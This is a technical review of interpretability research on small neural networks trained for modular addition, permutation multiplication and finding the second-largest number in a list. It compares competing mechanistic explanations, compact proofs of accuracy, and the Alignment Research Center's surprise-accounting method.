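McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. The networks did favour frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide it. Neurons for the two kinds of frequency also behaved alike. A prime modulus, such as 59 or 113, has no suitable factors.

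So they loosened the definition to allow approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a neuron's circle. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, numbers 8 apart are neighbours, so a neuron that peaks at 50 responds almost as strongly to 42 and 58, and only slightly less to 34 and 66. The wrong answers that score highly differ from one frequency to the next, so only the right answer scores highly at all of them, much as only 10 was on both lists. The Clock and the Pizza both fit this description, because it doesn't specify how a network gets from two inputs to a wave over the answers.

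### How many frequencies are enough

The exact theorem never needs many small moduli, because a number $n$ has at most about $\log n$ factors. McCracken and colleagues derive a similar result for approximate cosets. Suppose that a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random and counts them equally, so that the right answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ if

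$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.86, so four frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to five of the 56 available.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the settings. Requiring a 90% success rate raises the answer to six frequencies. The derivation is also partly heuristic, although McCracken and colleagues present the result as a theorem. It replaces the cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and it uses a rough approximation for factorials. Without the factorial approximation, the same calculation gives three frequencies instead of four.

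The growth in the number of frequencies with the modulus $n$ is a better test. With the same settings, a modulus of 4,999 needs only seven frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They receive each number in one-hot encoding, as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that number's place, and they learned every frequency, which for modulus 59 means 29 of them. He and colleagues' networks have the same design and also used every frequency. MLPs with a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding used only a few. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. The exception counts against their claim of universality, since they define the abstract algorithm as using a number of frequencies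 that grows like $\log n$.

The evidence that the neurons are waves is stronger. McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons of MLPs with one to four hidden layers, then replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in $a+b$, which involve products of the two inputs.

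Their work also explains why some of Zhong and colleagues' embeddings traced strange curves. If the two directions in a plot have different frequencies, the points don't form a circle even when each direction is a pure wave. But this doesn't account for all the non-circular networks. Zhong and colleagues' circularity score measures each direction separately, so pure waves would score well whatever their frequencies.

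The most specific support for the comparison with the theorem comes from 5,000 networks trained with modulus 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11. Networks of every architecture favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. The rotation account doesn't explain this, because such a frequency can't distinguish all 66 answers on its own. The researchers have since extended their account to elementary *p*-groups, where each element is a list of numbers and addition works place by place modulo a prime. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on these groups learn a multidimensional version of the theorem.

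### Disc and torus

If the Clock and the Pizza differ, they should differ in the inputs to the MLP, just after attention. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Model A and Model B and examined this stage in both. They grouped the neurons by frequency and recorded each group's inputs to the ReLU for all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

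They describe the input to a neuron as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, that is, $\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$. If both phases equal some $\phi$, this expands to

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

All the neurons in the group then depend on the same two numbers, whatever their phases. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. When plotted as points for every pair of inputs, they fill a disc.

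If $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ vary separately from neuron to neuron, the group depends on four numbers: the cosine and sine of $wa$, and those of $wb$. Each point then represents a position on one circle for $a$ and a position on another for $b$. The combinations of these positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Pairs that merge at the centre of a disc stay separate on a torus. Each neuron still responds weakly when $a$ and $b$ are a certain distance apart, but that distance depends on the gap between the neuron's two phases, which varies across the group. The group as a whole therefore responds about equally to every pair.

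Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both of the downloaded models and in an MLP that adds the two embeddings before its first layer. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings concatenated, four directions accounted for about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

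The 99% figure doesn't rule out a Clock, because a Clock also needs only two dimensions. But in a Clock, all pairs with the same sum land on the same point of a ring. Model B's points instead filled a disc almost identical to Model A's, with nearly opposite pairs close to the centre.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the group almost surely forms a disc if the phases for $a$ and $b$ are always equal, and a torus otherwise. The proof assumes that every neuron in the group receives a sum of two waves, that the two phases follow the same distribution, and that the phases vary continuously. A Clock is impossible under these assumptions, and they conclude that it "does not occur naturally in practice".

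The case against the Clock depends mainly on whether real neurons fit the first assumption. A Clock needs products of the two inputs' waves, and a sum of two waves contains no products.

To check this on a larger scale, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, the two kinds of transformer and the two kinds of MLP. For each neuron they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. When a neuron's phases are equal, this pair lies on the line $a=b$, and in both kinds of transformer most neurons' pairs were on or near it. The distributions of these pairs differed by 0.03 between the transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention, and by 0.17 between the transformers with ordinary attention and the concatenating MLPs, on a scale where 0 means identical.

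Some of their other results support Zhong and colleagues. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two transformer designs by 0.78 on the same kind of scale, although neither of the old measures classified every network correctly. Some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also received a wave in $a+b$, which requires multiplication in the attention heads. This fits the earlier finding that two of the four heads in Nanda and colleagues' transformer multiply.

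The reanalysis also leaves one of the original results unexplained. With a single circle left, Model B was equally accurate at all distances, whereas a pure disc should make accuracy vary with distance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks with ordinary attention depend less on distance if their frequencies compensate for one another, or if the phases of their neurons differ. The first explanation can't apply with only one circle left. The second is hard to reconcile with a group of neurons that varies almost entirely in two dimensions.

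The claim that the Clock doesn't arise in practice is therefore plausible if it means a pure Clock. The evidence fits better with ordinary transformers mostly using the Pizza algorithm and using the Clock to varying degrees. Zhong and colleagues had suggested that such hybrids exist.

### The level of description

McCracken and colleagues think much of the disagreement about universality comes from comparing networks at different levels of abstraction. Zhong and colleagues compared the circuits for single frequencies, while McCracken and colleagues compared the strategy of the whole network. Both comparisons can be correct, but a description can become so abstract that it would fit any solution.

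Saying that a neuron fires on an approximate coset adds little to saying that it computes a wave. The definition of an approximate coset allows any number of steps around the circle in either direction. A wave is positive on half of its circle, so a neuron's approximate coset can contain 57 of the 113 numbers. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem about which inputs activate a neuron.

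Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, set a much stricter standard. They count two networks as equivalent only if one's outputs are the other's multiplied by a single positive constant on every input. By this standard a pure Clock and a pure Pizza are different, because the Pizza's extra factor varies between input pairs. They can calculate how similar two networks are from the weights alone, but only for networks that multiply where ordinary ones use functions such as ReLU. When they compared copies of one network saved as it learned modular addition, they found that the network kept changing long after its accuracy on unseen pairs had become perfect, and that its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

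Even identical outputs don't show that two networks use the same algorithm. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table for modular addition with a single shared rule that gives the same predictions. Each entry in the table can change independently, whereas a change to the rule affects every sum. For modulus $p$, the table allows $p^2(p-1)$ independent changes and the rule allows $p-1$, or 100 and 4 for modulus 5. However, the count depends on which changes the researcher allows. The same trained MLP gave 100 when all its weights could vary freely and 4 when Lžičař counted only changes consistent with the shared rule. Untrained networks gave the same numbers. The method can therefore test a proposed mechanism but can't find one from a network's predictions.

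Each description of these networks is useful only if some observation could count against it.

| Description | What would count against it | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| The network adds correctly | A wrong answer | All the networks compared here pass, but so would a lookup table |
| It combines waves of a few frequencies (approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem) | Accuracy collapses when fitted waves replace the neurons, or the number of frequencies grows in proportion to the modulus | Accuracy survives, but one-hot MLPs with one hidden layer use every frequency |
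| Its first layer forms a disc or a torus | Pairs with the same sum land on one point of a ring | Discs in transformers, with product terms in some neurons |
| It is either a Clock or a Pizza | Many networks fall between the two | Transformers with ordinary attention cover a wide range |
| It computes the same function as another network, up to scale | No single constant turns one network's logits into the other's | Networks with different key frequencies fail |

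The right level of description depends on its purpose. Someone about to examine a new network for modular addition mainly needs to know to look for waves, but predicting the network's mistakes after damage takes more detail. When Zhong and colleagues left each model with one circle, Model A failed completely at particular distances and Model B didn't. Nobody could have predicted that difference just from knowing that both models combine waves.

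## Multiplying permutations: three explanations of the same networks

Three research teams studied the same kind of network on the same task, multiplying permutations, and each explained it differently. The dispute over modular addition was instead about whether different networks use the same algorithm.

The task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the table has 14,400 cells, and the network again trains on only part of it. The network is an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and a separate embedding for each input.

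Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that these networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, later in 2023) concluded that the networks detect cosets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2025) found structure that both earlier papers had missed.

### Groups, cosets and representations

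Suppose three cards, A, B and C, lie in places 1, 2 and 3. A permutation is an instruction for moving the cards between places, and there are six. Swapping the cards in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, turns ABC into BAC and then into BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. The result of combining permutations therefore depends on their order, unlike the result of adding numbers.

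A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the set. One element must change nothing, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and $(xy)z$ must equal $x(yz)$. The six permutations of three objects form a group called $S_3$, and the permutations of five objects form $S_5$. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group, with addition as the rule.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two permutations that leave the first card in place. The cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into sets of equal size. Here there is one coset for each place the first card can go. Dividing the permutations by which card ends up in place 1 gives a different set of cosets for the same subgroup. Either way, a coset contains all the permutations that share one partial fact, such as where the first card goes.

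A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For $S_3$, the three places can be the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation of the corners is then a rotation or a reflection. If corner 1 lies on the horizontal axis, the matrices for swapping corners 2 and 3 and for a third of a turn are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

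| ABC becomes | Place of the first card | Triangle | Trace | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | No change | 2 | +1 |
| ACB | 1 | Reflection | 0 | −1 |
| BAC | 2 | Reflection | 0 | −1 |
| CAB | 2 | Rotation | −1 | +1 |
| CBA | 3 | Reflection | 0 | −1 |
| BCA | 3 | Rotation | −1 | +1 |

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A permutation's sign is +1 if it can be made with an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. Signs multiply when permutations combine, so the sign is itself a representation that uses 1-by-1 matrices.

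Both these representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. The "standard" one has 4-by-4 matrices, which rearrange the five corners of the four-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

### Multiplying matrices

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the embeddings turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, and the neurons multiply these to get $\rho(ab)$. The output weights score each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. If $c$ is right, $c^{-1}$ undoes $ab$ and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With the triangle's matrices, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong ones score 0 or −1.

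The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a special case. Each frequency corresponds to a representation by 2-by-2 rotation matrices, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the rotation algorithm's score.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces of two representations, the sign and the standard one, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the rest of the logits did not hurt performance. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, which matches the total number of entries in the 1-by-1 sign matrix and the 4-by-4 standard matrix. The researchers also recovered the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' activations. Deleting the standard representation's part of $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing.

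This evidence shows that information about the product is present and that the network needs it, but not how the neurons compute the product. The entries of $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons for the standard representation, and most of the rest came from the two inputs separately. The first explanation of modular addition also left the step that needs multiplication unexplained.

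### Detecting cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and looked at the inputs to individual neurons. For most neurons, the input took only a few distinct values, and permutations in the same coset of some subgroup shared the same value. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups, so they could check all of them for every neuron.

In one of their examples, a neuron responds to whether the card that starts in place 5 finishes in place 1. It adds two numbers:

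- The shuffle that happens first contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, according to whether it moves the card from place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
- The shuffle that happens second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, according to whether the card it moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

The numbers cancel exactly when the two places match, which is when the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron also outputs zero for some mismatches, and another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. When either neuron fires, the card is not in place 1, and the output weights favour the permutations that put it elsewhere. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, which together identify every permutation.

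The sign needs a simpler version of this circuit. Every network had at least two neurons for it.

Removing every neuron that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still had 98% and 99% accuracy. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except the 1-by-1 sign matrices. They also showed that the earlier evidence about traces fits their account, because the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with a trace.

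But Wu and colleagues point out that many sets of numbers would cancel in the right places, and that some would also nearly cancel in the wrong places. The coset account doesn't determine which numbers a network uses or its exact output weights. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets generally mixes several.

### The vectors that both accounts missed

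Wu and colleagues found that each network contains a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute among themselves. In the triangle example, these are the three corners. For permutations of four objects, the vectors they extracted from a trained network formed the corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

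Let $x$ and $y$ be the inputs, with $y$ happening first, and let $z$ be a possible answer. If $a$ is now a fixed direction, and $b$ and $b'$ run over all pairs of corners, the circuit gives $z$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b\cdot\rho(z)b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b\cdot\rho(x)a \;-\; a\cdot\rho(y)b'\,\big].$$

Each pair has its own neuron or group of neurons. The first term inside the ReLU is the position, measured along $a$, of the corner that $x$ moves to $b$. The second is the position of the corner that $y$ moves $b'$ to. If these are the same corner, which happens when the combined permutation moves $b'$ to $b$, the terms cancel and the neuron outputs zero. When the neuron fires, it lowers the scores of the answers that move $b'$ to $b$, and the right answer can't be one of them.

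Suppose the triangle's corners lie at positions 1, 0 and −1 along $a$, and neither input moves anything. The right answer, ABC, then scores 2, while BAC and ACB score 0.5 and the other three score −1. Other inputs give the same six scores, assigned to different answers. So the network can find the right answer without multiplying two matrices, although its weights are made of matrix entries.

This explanation combines the two earlier ones. The neurons follow cosets because each one depends on where a single corner goes, and they follow representations because matrices move the corners. The values from −4 to 4 in the coset example are possible positions of five corners along $a$. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions. They also add an account of how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and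 how neurons for different pairs fit together.

### Interventions that also fit another algorithm

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by altering their networks in several ways and using the account to predict the results. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the identity alone, so a network can't use exact cosets, though it may use the approximate ones that McCracken and colleagues describe.

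| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

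The results go the same way in both columns. Stander and colleagues considered the absolute value test especially informative because it reduced the loss, which the matrix account didn't predict. But the test also reduced the loss for addition. In both kinds of network, the part of ReLU that isn't an absolute value cancels across neurons.

Passing an intervention may therefore give an explanation little support, even though failing one can refute it. The matrix account had also passed its own ablations. Both accounts correctly identified components that the network needs, but didn't fully explain how those components work together, which the ablations didn't test.

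### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, called a compact proof. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program has to be faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, since that would give the exact accuracy.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
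2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit exceeds the others in the idealised network. For the circuit above, one pair of inputs is enough, because every pair gives the same scores in a different order.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible error. The real network must get all of these right.

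A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weak but can't make it false. The idealised network it produces is unlike the real one, so the possible error is large. Explanations score better on this test when they are accurate and save work, as they do in a related method called surprise accounting.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. These times exclude finding the vectors in each network, a step the researchers had automated but often had to run several times. For a group of $n$ elements, the work grows as $n^2$ for the proof and $n^3$ for trying every pair.

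The coset account gave only a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The matrix account couldn't give a useful bound either, because it didn't specify what the ReLUs compute.

### The other 55 networks

The remaining networks also answered almost every pair correctly, so their poor guarantees are due to weaknesses in the explanation or the proof, not to the networks' performance. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation. In some, the direction $a$ varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms.

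That leaves about ten networks that fitted the explanation but got weaker guarantees. The weakness may come from the proof, which assumes that every small error works against the right answer. A poor guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a good one is strong evidence for it. The coset explanation's 0% should be read with the same caution, because all 100 networks did follow cosets.

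The individual neurons in the 55 networks look much like those in the other 45, and the differences are in how the neurons combine, so this is not a reason to think the 55 use an unrelated algorithm. Still, changing the random seed was enough to produce a network that the best available explanation doesn't fully cover. The explanation did worse on $A_5$, the group of even permutations of five objects, where 78% of networks departed from it.

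Theory also explains single neurons better than it explains how they work together. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of modular addition to every finite group. They prove that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, or a conjugate pair, and that its input and output weights align much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof again assumes squaring neurons and the complete table. Their account of how neurons work together covers only groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which excludes $S_5$.

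### Which representations a network learns

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ from different seeds. Most often a network learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned different ones or more than two. Networks generally learned the sign representation first, and the rest in no strict order of size. Across seven groups and two architectures, they concluded that the general method was the same but the representations varied, which is weak universality without strong universality.

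Some of the variation now has an explanation. Reversing the signs of the standard representation's matrices for odd permutations gives another representation of the same size. Networks learned this one much less often, which puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that its smallest set of vectors has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 pairs instead of 25. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 pairs, more than the number of neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it. But one of the five-dimensional representations would need 144, which is also too many, and some networks still learned it, presumably with pairs missing.

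The choice may also be more predictable than those 50 runs suggested. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (December 2026), Jeong, Kim and Hwang calculated from the multiplication table alone which directions the embeddings should come to occupy. For $S_5$ this left a tie between the standard representation and its relative. All 20 of their ordinary training runs settled on the representation that the coset circuits use, though a small change to the starting weights could reverse the outcome. Jeong and colleagues don't know why ordinary training favours that representation, but the difference between 25 and 100 pairs is an obvious candidate.

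A network confined to the predicted directions from the start generalised after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. For most of the delay, ordinary networks relied on the sign of the permutation, which can't raise accuracy above 1 in 60 because 60 permutations share each sign. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that networks with very small starting weights learn one representation at a time on a related task. The order in that task depends on how the inputs are encoded.

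### Facts beyond the trained task

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) examines MLPs and transformers trained on modular addition, permutations and the symmetries of polygons. It looks for three general facts about these groups that a mathematician who can combine their elements would also know.

There is some evidence that networks represent the fact that $a+b$ equals $b+a$. Partway through training, transformers gave the same answer to a pair and its reverse more often than they did to two different pairs with the same sum. Their activations for the two orders were also more alike. Part of this may come from the architecture, since a transformer uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

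The researchers found no evidence that networks treat the identity, the element that changes nothing, as special. No network could reliably combine the identity with an element that was missing from the training inputs. This is a hard test because training gives the network no information about what an unseen input symbol stands for.

Probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup, and did better than probes for random sets of the same size. One of these subgroups was the even permutations in $S_5$, which sign neurons would make easy to detect. However, the results varied widely between runs. This subgroup was detectable in transformers that took more than 100 epochs to learn $S_5$, but not in those that learned it within 20 to 50.

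## Finding the second-largest number: networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Researchers can explain much of what the networks that multiply permutations do, even though the output layer alone has more than 15,000 weights. Far smaller networks can be harder to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one the Center believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, but failed.

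The Center uses "fully understands" in an unusually strict sense. It wants to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples.

### The network, and a version built by hand

The task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

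A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads the list one number at a time. It has a hidden state, which is the list of activations of its $d$ hidden neurons, and it updates this state at every step using the same weights. The state starts as all zeros. Each new number $x$ changes it, and the state after the last number gives the logits:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(ux + Rh_{\text{old}}), \quad \text{logits} = Vh_{\text{final}}.$$

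Here $u$ holds the weights from the input to the hidden neurons, $R$ those from the old hidden state to the new one, and $V$ those from the final state to the logits. There is one logit per list position, counting from 0. With $d$ hidden neurons and a list of $n$ numbers, the network has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. This gives 10 parameters for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

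In a list of two, the second-largest number is just the smaller one. The Center found weights that solve this case perfectly:

$$u = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input (3, 1), the network works as follows.

1. It reads 3. The neurons receive 3 and −3, and ReLU turns the negative number into 0, so the state is (3, 0).
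2. It reads 1. The old state contributes (−3, 3) and the new input contributes (1, −1). The total is (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2).
3. The output weights give the logits (−2, 2). The second is higher, so the network chooses position 1, where the 1 is.

For any two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, the neurons receive $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$ at the second step, and the logits equal these differences. The higher logit therefore belongs to the smaller number.

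### Why the trained version makes mistakes

The trained 10-parameter network is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. To find out why, the Center first rescaled the network's neurons to make the input weights 1 and −1, without changing its outputs. The other weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes. In $R$, the negative weights lay between −1 and 0, and the positive ones were at least 1.

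The network's choice depends on $\Delta$, the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. This should be positive when $x_0$ is larger than $x_1$ and negative when it is smaller. Since the network has only ReLUs and no biases, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

for some fixed positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$.

In four of the wedges, only one hidden neuron is active at the end, and the difference between $a_0$ and $a_1$ pushes $\Delta$ towards the right answer. In the other two, both neurons are active. These two wedges contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer switches, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ need to be equal there. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

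Suppose $a_0$ is 1 and $a_1$ is larger by 1 part in 2,048. On the input (3, 2.999), $a_1x_1$ is about 3.0005, so $\Delta$ is slightly negative and the network wrongly picks position 0. It makes this kind of mistake only when the inputs lie in one of two slivers beside the line $x_0 = x_1$, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full turn:

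$$\frac{2/4{,}096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the error rate that the Center measured by running the network.

### Accuracy deduced from the weights

The Center calls a calculation like this a mechanistic estimate and treats it as the explanation of why the network performs well. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account of its work, gives the working rule of never assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour that has been checked.

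The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough argument from a network's structure predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred cases it has checked, so if there are about a million possible inputs, its estimate rises to just 0.0001. It goes higher only when someone supplies a structural reason for all the 1s.

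A mechanistic estimate can be worthless. For example, it could put a network's accuracy on lists of ten numbers at 10% only because there are ten positions to choose from. The Center therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is $p$, testing $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 tests typically miss the true figure by about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate must be at least that accurate using no more computation than those 10,000 runs. The estimate for the smallest network easily meets this standard, because a handful of operations gave the network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of random samples.

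The Center conjectures that some mechanistic method can always at least match sampling, if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. The method must give good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions, because advice for a single question could just contain the answer. For a trained network, researchers can average the squared error over copies with noise added to the weights or, preferably, over networks trained from different seeds.

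### Counting surprise

The other test is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves. Its unit is the bit, the surprise of calling one coin toss correctly, and

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences within the explanation, and the second measures how surprising the network's performance remains given that explanation.

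The Center demonstrates the method in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, these outputs carry 256 bits of surprise, one for each output that might have been FALSE.

Noting that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so a run of 256 TRUEs is now less surprising, and the total falls to $1 + 256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, which takes another 22 yes-or-no checks to confirm. Since either a statement or its negation must be true, the circuit always outputs TRUE. This leaves nothing to explain, and the total is 23 bits.

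These totals depend on which alternatives the researcher considers possible. The last gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only candidates and were equally likely.

For the smallest network, the count is as follows.

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in $R$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
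| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger, in the four wedges with one active neuron | 4 |
| That $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$, in the two wedges with both neurons active | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The remaining surprise after these checks is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact. The third row looks redundant, because in each of those four wedges $a_0$ divided by $a_1$ equals the size of one of the weights in $R$, and the second row already includes the comparison of that size with 1. Leaving out the third row would reduce the total to 36.

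The Center counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network. It considers 40 bits a plausible match, because training probably had to make $a_0$ and $a_1$ nearly equal to reach such high accuracy. This is a judgement, since the researchers didn't measure the optimisation separately.

They also admit that the explanation is close to brute force, because it goes through the wedges one by one. This becomes impractical as networks grow. The 432-parameter network applies ReLU 160 times to each list (16 neurons at ten steps), and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking every region would take far more than the 13,824 bits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each.

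### Four neurons and three numbers

The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The Center wouldn't accept a purely brute-force explanation for a network this deep, so the researchers also used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of separate calculations. Notes by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, give two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

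These estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. The Center thinks it has more or less a full understanding of the network, as measured by surprise accounting, but it is less sure of this than for the smallest network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy, so the researchers understood the task well enough to improve on the trained network.

### Sixteen neurons and ten numbers

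The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. Here the researchers looked for features, and found five neurons that form a fairly self-contained circuit. After rescaling, the weights of these neurons are all close to 1, −1 or 0. If $x$ is the newest number and $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ one step earlier, the new activations are approximately

$$\begin{aligned}
n_2' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4)\\
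n_4' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)\\
n_6' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x)\\
n_7' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x)\\
n_1' &= \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x).
\end{aligned}$$

The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the newest one (or 0 if no earlier number was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that value.

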